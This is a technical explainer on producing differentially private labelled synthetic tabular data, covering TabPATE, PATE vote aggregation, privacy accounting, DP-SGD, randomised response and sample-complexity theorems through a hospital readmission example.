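
The method relies on the fact that random values can form a realistic row in a table, because a table has relatively few columns, each with a known type and limits. For example, a random age, length of stay and blood pressure can describe a believable patient, whereas random pixels almost never form a photograph.

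A column's range doesn't show which values are common. If the hospital allows stays of 0 to 365 days, a bell curve around the midpoint makes six months the typical stay, and a uniform draw makes 92% of stays longer than 30 days. The hospital could instead base the distribution on published national figures for length of stay. Any distribution it chooses without looking at its records adds no privacy loss.

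Drawing each column separately also produces unrealistic patients. One row might describe a newborn with nine earlier admissions. Another might combine very low haemoglobin with very high haematocrit, although the two normally rise and fall together. A teacher's training data contains no similar patients, so the label may depend more on how the teacher extrapolates than on the hospital's data.

TabPATE releases a label only when enough teachers agree, which removes some of the rows that describe impossible patients. But its teachers are all the same frozen model with different patients in the context, so they may agree on a label for an impossible patient because they extrapolate in the same way. The rows that get through then take up space in the student's context without describing any patient the student will make predictions for.

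### Spending part of the budget on means and variances

Using a small part of the privacy budget to describe the columns can make the synthetic rows more like real patients' records. TabPATE sets this share of ε with a parameter, α. At α = 0, the rows are generated from the columns' ranges alone. If the total ε is 2 and 0.2 of it is used for column statistics, α is 0.1.

The method treats each patient's features as a vector and shrinks any vector longer than a fixed length C. It then releases three quantities with Gaussian noise:

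- the number of records, which one patient can change by at most 1;
- the sum of the feature vectors, which one patient can change by at most C;
- the sum of the squared features, which one patient can change by at most C².

These maximum changes, called sensitivities, determine how much noise each quantity needs. The last one is C² because squaring every entry of a vector gives a vector whose length is at most the square of the original length.

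TabPATE estimates each column's mean by dividing the noisy sum by the noisy count, and its variance by dividing the noisy sum of squares by the same count and subtracting the squared mean. It then draws each column from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and cuts off values outside the known range. Drawing rows is post-processing of the noisy statistics, so the hospital can draw as many as it likes without further privacy loss.

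The noise is a serious problem for small tables. Suppose the hospital has 1,000 patients and five columns, each scaled to run from 0 to 1, so C is √5, or 2.24. With ε = 0.2 for the column statistics and δ = 0.000005, a standard formula gives noise with a standard deviation of about 43 on the count, 97 on each column's sum and 216 on each sum of squares. The estimated average age is then typically off by about 11 years, on a scale from 0 to 110.

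The variance estimate is worse. If the patients' ages have a standard deviation of 20 years, the true variance on the scaled column is 0.033, but the noise on the average square has a standard deviation of 0.22. The estimate is therefore almost entirely noise and could easily be negative. More exact formulas reduce the noise by about a third, which isn't enough to make the estimate usable. With 50,000 patients, the noise would be 50 times smaller and both statistics would be usable.

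Alrawajfeh and colleagues release nearly the same statistics but use them to rescale columns before classification. They limit each column separately to the range from 0 to 1, so the squares are also at most 1 and their sum changes by at most √5 in this example, rather than 5. This reduces the noise on the sum of squares by more than half. If a column's estimated variance is still negative or close to zero, they set the whole column to zero.

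Even accurate means and variances give only a rough picture of the patients. Most hospital stays are short, but a few are very long. If the mean is 5 days and the standard deviation is 7, a normal distribution puts 24% of stays below zero, and TabPATE would turn these into stays of zero days. It would practically never generate a stay of eleven weeks. The columns also remain independent, so the newborn with nine earlier admissions can still appear.

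### How the choice of rows affects the student

A student can learn a distinction only if some labelled rows fall on each side of it. Suppose the readmitted patients all fall within one half of the range of each of five columns. That region is 1/32 of the space, so about 16 of 500 uniform rows will fall in it. If the region covers only a fifth of each range, it is 1/3,125 of the space, and usually none of the 500 rows will fall in it.

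Wilt, a dataset of 4,839 records with one rare class, appears to be such a case. At ε = 10, students trained on rows generated from DP means and variances reached a balanced accuracy of 0.88, compared with 0.63 for rows from the bell curve and 0.62 for uniform rows. Results for the uniform rows varied widely between runs. Wahdany and colleagues attribute the gain to having more rows near the relevant part of the data.

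Their other datasets gave the opposite result. The table shows balanced accuracy at ε = 10. Always guessing one class scores 50%.

| Dataset | Records | Real rows treated as public | Column ranges | DP means and variances |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blood Transfusion | 748 | 60.0% | 55.0% | 51.9% |
| Credit-G | 1,000 | 54.6% | 56.5% | 50.0% |
| Diabetes | 768 | 63.6% | 75.7% | 63.8% |
| Phoneme | 5,404 | 72.3% | 72.5% | 67.4% |
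| Wilt | 4,839 | 89.7% | 62.7% | 88.4% |

On Credit-G, a dataset of loan applicants labelled as good or bad risks, students trained on rows generated from DP means and variances scored exactly 50.0% in every run. They had almost certainly learned to predict the same label for everyone, possibly because the rows clustered around the average applicant. Nearly every teacher would label that applicant a good risk, so the release would contain little or nothing about bad risks. Noise in the variances may also have contributed, since Credit-G has only 1,000 records and 20 columns.

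Wahdany and colleagues conclude that ranges are enough for balanced classes, while imbalanced datasets benefit from a small positive alpha. Their results only weakly support the claim about imbalanced datasets. The smaller class makes up about 30% of Credit-G and 24% of Blood Transfusion, and ranges did better than DP statistics on both. On Bank Marketing, where the smaller class is about 12%, ranges scored 63.8% and DP statistics 58.5%. On Adult Income the two were practically equal. Wilt is the only classification dataset where the statistics clearly helped, and most of that benefit disappeared at ε = 1. There the statistics scored 59.9% and ranges 56.8%, a difference well within the variation between runs.

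The case for a positive alpha is stronger when the label is a number, such as a house price. Spending part of the budget on column statistics reduced the student's error on seven of eight such datasets at ε = 10. The average error fell from 0.806 to 0.759, on a scale where always predicting the mean scores 1. The error fell most on California Housing, from 0.741 to 0.596.

Six of the eight datasets used α = 0.05, but California Housing used 0.21 and Wine Quality 0.38. Such specific values suggest tuning, and a hospital that tuned α on its private records would have to count that against its privacy budget as well. It could instead tune α on a public dataset with a similar number of rows, similar columns and a similarly rare outcome.

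For a table of 1,000 patients, ranges are the better starting point. They did better than DP statistics on all three small datasets above, and they leave the whole privacy budget for labels.

### Where the column ranges come from

Drawing synthetic rows from column ranges adds no privacy loss only if the ranges themselves reveal nothing about the private table. Taking each column's minimum and maximum from that table can reveal that someone is in it, because an extreme value often belongs to one person. Suppose the 34-year-old's 77 days are the longest stay in the hospital's table and the next longest is 49 days. Uniform draws between 0 and 77 put about 180 of 500 rows above 49 days. The range would end at 49 without that patient, so no such row could occur. An attacker who knows the other 999 records can therefore be sure that the patient is in the table after seeing a single synthetic stay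 of 60 days.

Extreme values can also expose errors in the records. The lowest heart rate in the maternal health dataset that Alrawajfeh and colleagues used is 7 beats per minute, which must be a faulty entry. Publishing the column's true range would reveal that entry.

Taking the categories and limits from public documentation avoids this. A codebook lists the permitted categories, a measuring instrument has known limits, and a hospital for adults can set the minimum age at 18. Where the documentation gives no limit, someone has to guess one without looking at the data.

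Alrawajfeh and colleagues tested whether a language model can make these guesses. They gave Gemini 2.5 Flash public descriptions of the numeric columns in five datasets, but no data values or search tool, and asked it for a lower and an upper limit for each column. They used these limits to rescale the columns privately for PrivTab, their own DP classifier, and compared the results with those from the true minima and maxima. The total privacy budget was equivalent to about ε = 1.6 at δ = 0.00001.

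The guessed limits did about as well as the true ones on four of the five datasets. The classifier's AUC, the chance that it ranks a positive case above a negative one, was 0.878 against 0.877 on Bank Marketing and 0.730 against 0.724 on Pima Diabetes. On the maternal health data it fell from 0.789 to 0.731, probably because Gemini's limits were too wide. Wider limits require more noise, and Gemini allowed body temperatures from 80 to 110 degrees Fahrenheit, while the recorded values ran from 98 to 103.

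A hospital with an unpublished table may find the task harder, because all five datasets are public and Gemini may have seen them in training. For the number of pregnancies in Pima Diabetes, Gemini chose a maximum of 17 and described this as "conservative" and "medically plausible". The highest value in the dataset is also 17, though this could be a coincidence.

The test also concerned rescaling, where wide limits do less harm than when the hospital draws rows from them. If the hospital drew uniform rows from Gemini's limits for the six maternal health columns, only about 2 rows in 500 would fall within the recorded range on every column. For bank balances, Gemini's limits ran from −100,000 to 1,000,000, about ten times the width of the recorded range, so about nine in ten uniform rows would have a balance outside that range. A clinician who narrowed the limits using published reference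 values, without consulting the hospital's records, would bring many more rows close to real patients without weakening privacy.

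## Labelling the rows under differential privacy

The hospital now has 500 synthetic rows with an empty readmission column. If an ordinary model filled in that column, one patient's record could decide some of the labels, as the 34-year-old's did in the nearest-neighbour example. To limit one record's influence under differential privacy (DP), the hospital can split its records among many models and add noise to their vote, as TabPATE does. It can also train a single model under DP and use it to label every row.

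### How a noisy vote works

The vote on one synthetic row has five steps.

1. The hospital splits its 1,000 records into K disjoint parts. In this example K is 50, and each part holds 20 records.
2. It makes one teacher from each part. In TabPATE, every teacher is the same frozen tabular foundation model with a different part in its context, so this step needs no training.
3. Each teacher predicts a label for the row, and the hospital counts the votes, say 41 for "not readmitted" and 9 for "readmitted".
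4. The hospital adds separate random noise to each count, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of 10.
5. It publishes the label with the higher noisy count and keeps the counts themselves secret.

Each record belongs to one part, so removing a patient affects only one teacher. That teacher's prediction might change on every row, and the privacy argument allows for this. On each row where it changes, one count falls by 1 and the other rises by 1, so 41 to 9 becomes 40 to 10 or 42 to 8. Noise of about 10 votes hides most of that difference.

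The argument fails if a record can affect other teachers indirectly. Suppose the hospital sorts its table by admission date and gives the first 20 records to the first teacher, the next 20 to the second, and so on. Removing the earliest patient then moves one record from each later group into the group before it, which changes all 50 teachers. Assigning each record to a part at random, independently of the others, avoids this. Rescaling a column by its average over the whole table also makes every teacher depend on every record.

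The hospital can also protect whole patients instead of single rows by sending all of a patient's stays to the same teacher. Removing a patient with three stays then changes only one vote, so the labelling guarantee covers the patient at the stated epsilon rather than three times that value.

The noise overturns the majority when it adds more to the smaller count than to the larger one, and the difference exceeds the gap between the counts. The difference between the two noise values has a standard deviation of 10 × √2, or about 14.1. A 41 to 9 vote has a gap of 32, so the noise overturns it about 1% of the time. A 27 to 23 vote has a gap of only 4, so the published label differs from the majority about 39% of the time.

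### From Hamm and colleagues to TabPATE

*Learning Privately from Multiparty Data* (Hamm, Cao and Belkin, 2016) considers institutions that each train a classifier on their own records. The classifiers vote on labels for a set of public rows, and a new classifier learns from those labelled rows. The method adds the noise to this final classifier, not to the votes.

Hamm and colleagues' scheme needed a great deal of noise when it used plain majority labels. If the other classifiers are tied on every row, replacing one can flip every label and produce an entirely different final classifier. Recruiting more institutions doesn't remove this worst case. They instead weighted each row by the share of classifiers that voted for each label. One classifier out of M can change that share by only 1/M, so the noise shrinks as M grows. But the proof requires a linear final classifier, and the privacy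 guarantee covers only that classifier, not the labelled rows, so the hospital could not publish its table this way. They also considered adding noise to the votes themselves, but rejected this as impractical because the noise would have to grow in proportion to the number of rows.

In *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data*, Papernot, Abadi and colleagues (2016) made noisy votes practical by labelling few rows and bounding the total privacy loss much more tightly. Their method, Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), works with any kind of teacher and student. In a test that closely resembles the hospital's problem, they trained 250 random forests on 34,104 records of diabetic patients, about 136 records each, to predict readmission within 30 days. The forests labelled 500 rows at ε = 1.44, and a student trained on those rows reached 93.9%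 accuracy, almost the same as a model trained directly on the private records.

The original PATE drew its noise from the Laplace distribution, which produces large values fairly often. *Scalable Private Learning with PATE* (Papernot, Song and colleagues, 2018) switched to Gaussian noise. If the winner of a two-way vote leads by four times the noise scale, Laplace noise overturns the result 2.7% of the time and Gaussian noise 0.2%. The 2018 version also leaves rows unlabelled when the teachers disagree on them. On Adult, a table of census records, the two changes reduced the privacy loss for about 500 labels from ε = 2.66 to 1.90, while the student's accuracy rose slightly, from 83.0% to 83.7%.

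PromptPATE, from *Flocks of Stochastic Parrots* (2023), applied the vote to frozen language models. Each teacher is the same model with different private examples in its prompt, and the labelled public rows become the student's prompt. TabPATE, by Wahdany and colleagues, applies this method to tabular foundation models and replaces the public rows with synthetic ones. It uses the 2018 procedure, Confident-GNMax, for the vote.

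### The agreement check

Confident-GNMax has a threshold T and two noise levels, σ₁ for the check and σ₂ for the vote. The number of teachers that vote for class c on a given row is n_c.

1. The hospital adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₁ to the largest count. If max n_c + noise is below T, it refuses to label the row and drops it.
2. Otherwise, it adds fresh Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ₂ to every n_c and publishes the class with the highest result.

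The check needs its own noise because a refusal also reveals something about the votes. In the 2018 paper, Papernot and colleagues looked for thresholds between 60% and 80% of the number of teachers. They often made σ₁ much larger than σ₂, because the check adds to the privacy loss for every row, while labelling adds to it only for rows that pass. Some of their experiments were stricter. On Adult, they set T to 300 with only 250 teachers and a σ₁ of 200, so even a unanimous vote passed only 40% of the time.

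Suppose the hospital sets T to 35, σ₁ to 15 and σ₂ to 10. A 41 to 9 vote then passes the check 66% of the time, and a 27 to 23 vote passes 30% of the time. The check is a crude filter because noise of 15 is large for counts that cannot exceed 50. Even so, if the vote is 41 to 9 on half the rows and 27 to 23 on the other half, the check lowers the share of published labels that differ from the majority from 20% to 13%.

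### What 100 labels cost

Zero-concentrated DP is a variant of DP that measures the cost of each step by a number ρ (rho) and gives a tighter total than adding up epsilons. Shah, Bramblett and colleagues (2026), in *PriTabICL*, a paper on private examples for language-model prompts, set out the three rules needed here:

- Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, on an output that one record can change by at most Δ, costs ρ = Δ² / (2σ²).
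- The costs of successive steps add up.
- A total of ρ guarantees (ε, δ)-DP with ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

One teacher can change two counts by 1 each. The length of that change is Δ = √(1² + 1²) = √2, so with σ = 10 each label adds ρ = 2/200 = 0.01 to the privacy loss. A hundred labels add up to ρ = 1, which is ε = 7.8 at δ = 0.00001.

The agreement check uses less of the privacy budget than the vote, because one teacher can change the largest count by at most 1. With σ₁ = 15, each check adds ρ = 1/450, or 0.0022. Checking 100 rows that all pass brings the total to ρ = 1.22, or ε = 8.7. If some rows fail, the hospital has to check more rows to get 100 labels. With the even mix of close and clear votes above, it would need about 210 checks, for a total of ε = 9.7. Without the check, the hospital could use the same privacy budget to reduce the noise in the vote, but about 18% of the labels would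 then differ from the majority, compared with 13% with the check. The check is therefore the better use of the budget for this mix of rows.

Labelling all 500 rows with σ = 10 and no check would give ε = 20.2, which is practically no worst-case guarantee. More noise lowers ε but makes the labels less reliable. Producing 100 labels at ε = 1 requires a σ of about 69, which is more than the number of teachers, and the noise then overturns even a unanimous vote 30% of the time. By this accounting, a hospital with 1,000 patients and 50 teachers cannot get 100 reliable labels at ε = 1.

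With so few labels available, it matters which rows receive them. In their 2016 paper, Papernot and colleagues trained a student on the first labels, found the rows on which it was least confident, and had the teachers label those next. For the same number of labels, accuracy was 4 to 10 percentage points higher than with arbitrary rows. The hospital could choose rows this way from a large pool of synthetic rows without further privacy loss, provided the student learns only from published labels. But the teachers may also disagree on these rows, and labels are least reliable when the vote is close.

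### Lower costs when the teachers agree

The privacy loss of 0.01 per label is a worst-case figure applied to every row. If all 50 teachers agree, one changed vote hardly alters the probability of the published label, so the actual loss is much smaller. Data-dependent accounting therefore calculates the loss from the real vote counts. The formula in the 2018 paper uses the probability that the noise overturns the majority, and the loss approaches zero as that probability does.

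The table applies the formula to 100 rows with identical votes, again with σ = 10, δ = 0.00001 and no agreement check.

| Vote on every row | Labels that differ from the majority | Worst-case ε | Data-dependent ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 to 0 | 0.02% | 7.8 | 1.7 |
| 41 to 9 | 1.2% | 7.8 | 4.6 |
| 27 to 23 | 39% | 7.8 | 7.8 |

Under data-dependent accounting, close votes use the most privacy budget and give the worst labels, so an agreement check that removes them improves the labels and saves budget. The check also improves the labels under worst-case accounting, but there it always increases the budget needed for a given number of labels.

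PATE's low epsilons depend heavily on data-dependent accounting. For 100 labels on handwritten digits, simple addition gives ε = 10, a better composition theorem gives 5.80, and data-dependent accounting gives 2.04. For the 500 readmission labels, the same theorem gives about 15.7 and data-dependent accounting gives 1.44, so the forests must have agreed strongly on nearly every row. A hospital whose teachers disagreed more often would have a much higher ε for the same number of labels.

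A data-dependent epsilon is computed from the private records, so publishing the exact figure leaks information. The 2018 paper solves this by adding noise to the reported epsilon, which raises it by less than half. The 2016 figures, including the 1.44, don't include this correction. If the hospital keeps labelling until the data-dependent total reaches its limit, the number of rows in the release also depends on the secret votes. A worst-case epsilon avoids both problems because it depends only on how many rows the hospital checked and labelled.

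Wahdany and colleagues stop labelling when the privacy budget runs out, but they don't say which privacy accounting method they used. They also don't report the number of teachers, the threshold or the noise levels, so it is unclear how many labels their experiments produced for a given epsilon.

*Model-Agnostic Private Learning via Stability* (Bassily, Thakkar and Thakurta, 2018) makes even greater use of agreement. Its algorithm measures how far each vote is from having a different winner and compares that distance with a noisy threshold. Rows with stable votes use almost none of the privacy budget, so the budget only has to cover a preset number of unstable ones. The amount of private data needed grows roughly with the square root of the number of unstable rows, not the total number of rows.

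This greatly reduces the privacy loss if unstable rows are rare. Papernot and colleagues considered a related technique for their 2018 method and concluded that it did not seem to reduce the privacy loss. The reduction may also be small for synthetic rows drawn from column ranges, if the teachers often predict different labels for unrealistic patients.

### Choosing the number of teachers

With more teachers, the same percentage of agreement produces a wider gap in votes, so the hospital can add more noise without getting more wrong labels. But each teacher then has fewer records to learn from. The table shows both effects for the hospital's 1,000 records, assuming that 82% of the teachers agree, as in the 41 to 9 vote, and that there is enough noise to overturn 1.2% of such votes. The last column assumes that 10% of the patients were readmitted.

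| Teachers | Records each | Noise (σ) | ε for 100 labels | Chance that a teacher has no readmitted patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 40 | 5 | 17.6 | 1.5% |
| 50 | 20 | 10 | 7.8 | 12% |
| 100 | 10 | 20 | 3.6 | 35% |
| 200 | 5 | 40 | 1.8 | 59% |

A teacher with no example of a readmitted patient in its context will vote "not readmitted" on every row. With 200 teachers, most would do this, so nearly every label would be "not readmitted" whatever the row contained. The teachers would agree strongly and the privacy loss would be small, but the labels would be worthless for predicting readmission. Strong agreement and low privacy loss are therefore not enough to show that K is well chosen.

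Weak teachers can still produce a good vote if they make different mistakes. In the 2016 experiments, Papernot and colleagues split the handwritten digits among 250 teachers. The average teacher was right 83.9% of the time, but the noisy vote was right 93.2% of the time. However, each of those teachers had about 240 images, while each teacher in the hospital's case has 20 records.

A larger table eases the problem. With 50,000 patients, the hospital could have 1,000 teachers with 50 records each. Assuming the same 82% agreement, they could label 1,000 rows at ε = 1.1.

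As with α, tuning K on the private records would use up privacy budget, so the hospital should choose K on a similar public dataset.

### Labels that are numbers

When the outcome is a number, such as the length of a patient's next stay, TabPATE averages the K teachers' predictions instead of counting votes. It first scales the outcome to run from 0 to 1 and clips each prediction to that range. One record can affect only one teacher's prediction, so it can change the mean by at most 1/K. The hospital adds Gaussian noise to the mean, clips the result to the same range, and converts it back to days.

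With 50 teachers the sensitivity is 0.02. With ρ = 0.01 per label, as before, the noise has a standard deviation of 0.14, which is 4.2 days if the scale runs from 0 to 30 days. When the teachers' mean is 6 days, a typical label therefore lies between about 2 and 10 days. A hundred such labels again give a total of ε = 7.8.

This noise is independent from row to row, so a student can partly average it out, but the final cut-off adds an error that doesn't average out. For example, if the teachers' mean is 1 day, many noisy values fall below zero and become 0, which raises the average label to 2.2 days.

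The range of the outcome, like the ranges of the features, has to come from public knowledge. A wider range requires more noise, and a scale from 0 to 365 days would increase the noise to 52 days. A scale from 0 to 30 days treats every longer stay as 30 days. Adding teachers reduces the noise, and 500 teachers would bring it down to 0.4 days on the 30-day scale. The regression version doesn't check whether the teachers agree, so every row uses the same amount of the privacy budget even if their predictions are far apart.

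### The guarantee for the whole release

The proof that TabPATE's labelled release satisfies (ε, δ)-DP takes the two stages, generating the rows and labelling them, one at a time.

The noise on the column statistics makes the first stage (αε, δ/2)-DP, where α is the share of ε allocated to those statistics. If α is zero, this stage doesn't use the records.

In the second stage, for any given set of rows, adding or removing one record changes at most one teacher's vote on each row. The hospital sets the noise and the number of labels so that all the checks and votes together are ((1 − α)ε, δ/2)-DP.

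By composition, the two stages together are (ε, δ)-DP. Anything the recipient does with the release is post-processing.

When α is zero, the theorem leaves half of δ unused. Releasing the 100 labels requires ε = 7.8 at δ = 0.00001 and ε = 8.0 at half that δ, so the hospital can lower ε slightly by using all of δ for the labels. When α is above zero, giving all of a patient's stays to a single teacher is no longer enough to protect them all, because the noise on the column statistics protects only one row.

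The proof also assumes that nothing else about the release depends on the private records. The hospital must set K, T, α and the noise levels without consulting them, and must not use them to correct the labels afterwards. If an analyst deletes every row whose published label differs from the true majority, the remaining rows reveal the majority exactly, so the noise no longer protects the records.

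### One teacher trained under differential privacy

The other route is to train a single teacher on all 1,000 of the hospital's records under DP, usually with DP-SGD. At each training step, DP-SGD calculates how each record would adjust the model's weights, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, and adds noise to the sum. The finished model is itself a DP output, so labelling is post-processing and uses no more of the privacy budget, whether the hospital labels 100 rows or 100,000. For the same reason, the hospital can publish the model's probabilities as well as its hard labels.

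The noise affects the teacher's accuracy instead. Bassily and colleagues point out that accuracy guarantees for models trained this way usually get worse as the number of dimensions grows. When teachers vote, each one learns without noise, and the privacy loss depends on the number of labels, not the size of the model. DP-SGD also doesn't suit a frozen tabular foundation model, because it changes the model's weights, so the single teacher would normally be a conventional neural network.

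In experiments by Wahdany and colleagues, such a network had an average balanced accuracy of 51.9% at ε = 1 and 52.3% at ε = 10, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures may be wrong, because the paper reports exactly the same averages and standard deviations for two unrelated methods, which suggests a copying error.

On handwritten digits, PATE reached 98.0% accuracy at ε = 2.04, compared with an earlier DP-SGD result of 97% at ε = 8. PATE had an advantage in this comparison because its student also used thousands of public, unlabelled images and the DP-SGD study started from a weaker model. A single DP model can also do well on tables, as PrivTab's results on Bank Marketing show.

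A single DP teacher is most attractive when the recipient needs many rows. At σ = 10, voting with the 50 teachers would already give ε = 31.5 for 1,000 labels. Voting suits a large table better, when the student needs only a few hundred labelled rows.

### Randomised response on an ordinary teacher's labels

Some work on data-free distillation keeps a single ordinary teacher and randomises its labels. *Privacy-Preserving Student Learning with Differentially Private Data-Free Distillation* (Liu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) trains a generator to produce images that the teacher classifies confidently. The teacher labels these images, and randomised response, extended to more than two classes, then protects the labels.

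With ten classes and ε = 1, plain randomised response would keep 23% of the labels. Liu and colleagues raise this share by using the student's predictions to narrow the choice to k plausible classes. If the teacher's label is one of them, they keep it with probability e^ε / (e^ε + k − 1), which is 73% for two classes. If it isn't, they pick one of the k classes at random. For a yes-or-no outcome such as readmission, k is always 2, so narrowing the choice doesn't help.

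The student reached 97.6% accuracy on handwritten digits at ε = 1, while the best competing method that protects whole records reached 71.2%. The comparison is misleading because ε bounds different things in the two methods. For the student, ε limits what a published label reveals about the teacher's answer on one synthetic image, but not what all the labels together reveal about one private record. Removing a record can change the teacher, which may change its answers on many images at once.

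In the nearest-neighbour example, suppose the 34-year-old's record determines the labels of 20 synthetic rows. If the hospital randomises each label at ε = 1, simple addition guarantees that patient only ε = 20. In the worst case, one record could affect all 500 labels, so guaranteeing ε = 10 for every patient by simple addition would require randomising each label at ε = 0.02, which leaves 50.5% of the labels unchanged. Zero-concentrated accounting raises this to only about 52%, which is still almost pure noise. A vote avoids this problem because one record can change only one of the 50 teachers, however many rows the hospital labels.

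The 2024 method also trains its generator directly against the ordinary teacher, without noise, so the label guarantee doesn't cover what the images themselves reveal. *Privacy-Preserving Model Transcription with Differentially Private Synthetic Distillation* (Liu, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a successor that fixes this by training the generator against the student, which learns only from the randomised labels. Its theorem for randomised response still covers only the labels, so its epsilon doesn't grow with the number of synthetic images. The paper also offers a version with Gaussian noise, intended to protect the underlying data as well, whose privacy loss grows with the number of images and training rounds. Both papers report experiments only on images.

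## How accurate a model trained on the release is

The student learns from a few hundred noisy labels on invented patients, so it is usually less accurate than a model trained on the real records. In published tests, the loss ranges from almost nothing to nearly all of the model's predictive power. Theorems about teacher votes explain part of this range by relating a student's error to the number of private records, but they assume that the unlabelled rows describe real people.

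### How many private records a vote needs

In the theorems, V is the VC dimension of the student's prediction rules, a measure of their flexibility. It is the largest number of patients for whom the rules can produce every possible combination of labels. For example, rules of the form "readmitted if the stay is longer than t days" can give a single patient either label. But if one patient stayed three days and another eight, no value of t labels only the three-day patient "readmitted", so V is 1. Rules that compare a weighted score from nine columns with a cut-off have V = 10.

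Let r be the target error, the share of new patients for whom the student may be wrong. In the noise-free case, where some rule of the chosen kind predicts every outcome correctly, an ordinary learner needs about V/r records, or 100 when V = 10 and r = 0.1. Bassily and colleagues prove that learning through a private vote takes about (V/r)^1.5 records, or 1,000 for the same values. Both figures leave out constants and logarithms, so they are useful only for comparing the methods.

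The 1,000 comes from the following reasoning, with ε = 1:

1. Ten teachers get 100 records each. A teacher with 100 records is wrong on about V/100 of rows, or 10%.
2. On 1,000 unlabelled rows, each teacher makes about 100 mistakes, so the ten make 1,000 between them.
3. Call a row unclear if at least a third of the teachers are wrong about it. Each unclear row accounts for more than three mistakes, so there are at most 300 such rows. On all the others, the correct label has a comfortable lead.
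4. The voting method spends its privacy budget only on unclear rows, and the number of teachers it needs grows with the square root of their number. Ignoring the factor of 3 leaves 100 unclear rows, and √100 gives the ten teachers of step 1.
5. About 10% of the labels may therefore be wrong. A student with V = 10 needs about V/r² rows to learn from labels of this quality, which is the 1,000 of step 2.

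With 500 records, the same reasoning leads to 20 teachers with 25 records each, and 40% of the rows are unclear and so have unreliable labels, four times the share with 1,000 records.

The missing constants are huge. The version of the proof in *Revisiting Model-Agnostic Private Learning* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) requires about 116,000 teachers to label 1,000 rows, 100 of them unclear, at ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a hospital with 1,000 patients, although voting works in practice with far fewer teachers than the proof requires.

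### When outcomes are noisy

Readmission labels are noisy because two patients with identical features can have different outcomes. With noisy labels, an ordinary learner needs about V/r² records, or 1,000 in the example, to come within r of the best rule's error. The bound of Bassily and colleagues rises to V^1.5/r^2.5 records, or 10,000.

Their guarantee also becomes weaker, because it allows the student's error to be several times that of the best rule. *Privately Answering Classification Queries in the Agnostic PAC Model* (Nandi and Bassily, 2019) gives a factor of about three. If the best rule misclassifies 10% of patients, the student can misclassify about 30% and still satisfy the theorem. When only 10% of patients are readmitted, a student that predicts "not readmitted" for everyone has a lower error rate, 10%.

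Nandi and Bassily remove this factor by first replacing the private labels with those of a well-chosen rule, which makes the problem noise-free. For V = 10 and r = 0.1, their bound is 1,000 private records, the same as without privacy.

Alon, Bassily and Moran (2019), in *Limits of Private Learning with Access to Public Data*, also arrive at 1,000 private records, plus about V/r = 100 unlabelled public rows. In their formula, privacy starts to require extra records only when ε falls below r, so at ε = 1 it increases the number of records by at most a constant factor. Their method lists one candidate rule for every way in which the rules can label the 100 public rows, then uses differentially private selection, rather than a vote, to choose a candidate that fits the private records. For V = 10, the list can contain 19 trillion candidates. Liu and colleagues point out that neither this method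 nor Nandi and Bassily's can run efficiently.

Liu and colleagues improve the analysis of voting. Their main observation is that the teachers need to agree with one another, even if they are sometimes wrong about the patients. If nearly all of them settle on the best rule, the student can copy it from almost noise-free labels, even though the rule itself is sometimes wrong. The student then needs only V/r = 100 rows instead of 1,000. With fewer rows to label, there are fewer unclear votes, so the number of private records needed drops to V^1.5/(rε), or 316 at ε = 1.

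| Result | Outcomes | Private records | For V = 10, r = 0.1, ε = 1 | Unlabelled rows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privacy | noise-free | V/r | 100 | none |
| Bassily and colleagues | noise-free | (V/r)^1.5 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Liu and colleagues | noise-free or mildly noisy | V^1.5/(rε) | 316 | 100 |
| No privacy | noisy | V/r² | 1,000 | none |
| Bassily and colleagues | noisy | V^1.5/r^2.5 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
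| Alon and colleagues | noisy | V/r² | 1,000 | 100 |
| Nandi and Bassily | noisy | V/r² · max(1, r√V) | 1,000 | 100 |

The figure of 316 private records applies to the vote that uses privacy budget only on unclear rows. With a plain vote and Gaussian noise, which is closer to TabPATE's method, the requirement goes back up to about 1,000 private records, still with 100 unlabelled rows.

"Mildly noisy" means that no patient has a nearly even chance of readmission. If some do, more records are needed. For example, if the share of patients whose chance lies within t of 50% grows in proportion to t, the bound rises from 316 records to about 31,600.

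If the noise is unrestricted, a vote among the teachers may never find the best rule, however many records the hospital has. Suppose three rules are all right about the same 55% of patients, and each is also right about a different 15%, so each has an accuracy of 70%. If a third of the teachers learn each rule, the vote is right about only 55% of patients, because two thirds of the teachers are wrong about each of the others. More records don't help, because the three rules are equally accurate and the teachers stay split among them.

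### What the theorems require of the rows

The voting theorems assume that the unlabelled rows come from the same population as the private records. They use this assumption to bound the teachers' mistakes. Teachers trained on real patients should be accurate on similar rows, but the proof doesn't cover their answers on implausible rows, such as a newborn with nine earlier admissions. The theorems also use the assumption to extend the student's accuracy on the labelled rows to new patients.

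Alon and colleagues show that some public unlabelled rows are necessary for learning rules that compare a continuous measurement, such as a laboratory value, with a cut-off. Without them, no differentially private method can learn such rules reliably for every population, and coming within r of the best rule's accuracy takes at least on the order of 1/r public rows. If the joint distribution of the features is fully known, privacy requires almost no extra records, but a hospital rarely knows more than its columns' ranges and perhaps a few published averages.

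The rows don't have to match the population exactly. Block, Bun and colleagues (2024), in *Oracle-Efficient Differentially Private Learning with Public Data*, fit a rule to the private data, add noise to its predictions on the public rows, and publish the rule that comes closest to the noisy predictions. Their accuracy guarantee holds if every kind of patient is at most a fixed number of times as common among the private records as among the public rows, while their privacy guarantee holds no matter how much the two differ.

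Rows drawn uniformly from column ranges can meet this condition, but the ratio may be very large. Suppose the patients are spread evenly over half the range of each of five columns. Patients are then 32 times as common in that region as synthetic rows, so a student that is wrong on 1% of synthetic rows could be wrong on up to 32% of patients. Guaranteeing an error of at most 10% on patients would require an error of at most 0.31% on synthetic rows. With V = 10, that takes about 3,200 labelled rows instead of 100. With twenty such columns, the ratio is about a million.

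Two other works allow the unlabelled data to differ from the labelled data. *Realizable Learning is All You Need* (2021) observes that unlabelled data "probably won't match the labeled data exactly" and proves that private learning remains possible if ordinary learning works despite the same mismatch. *PILLAR* (2023), a method for linear classifiers, has a guarantee that still holds when the two sources differ somewhat. Its motivating case is a dataset in which some patients have volunteered to make their records public. Those records resemble the other patients' records far more than uniform random rows do.

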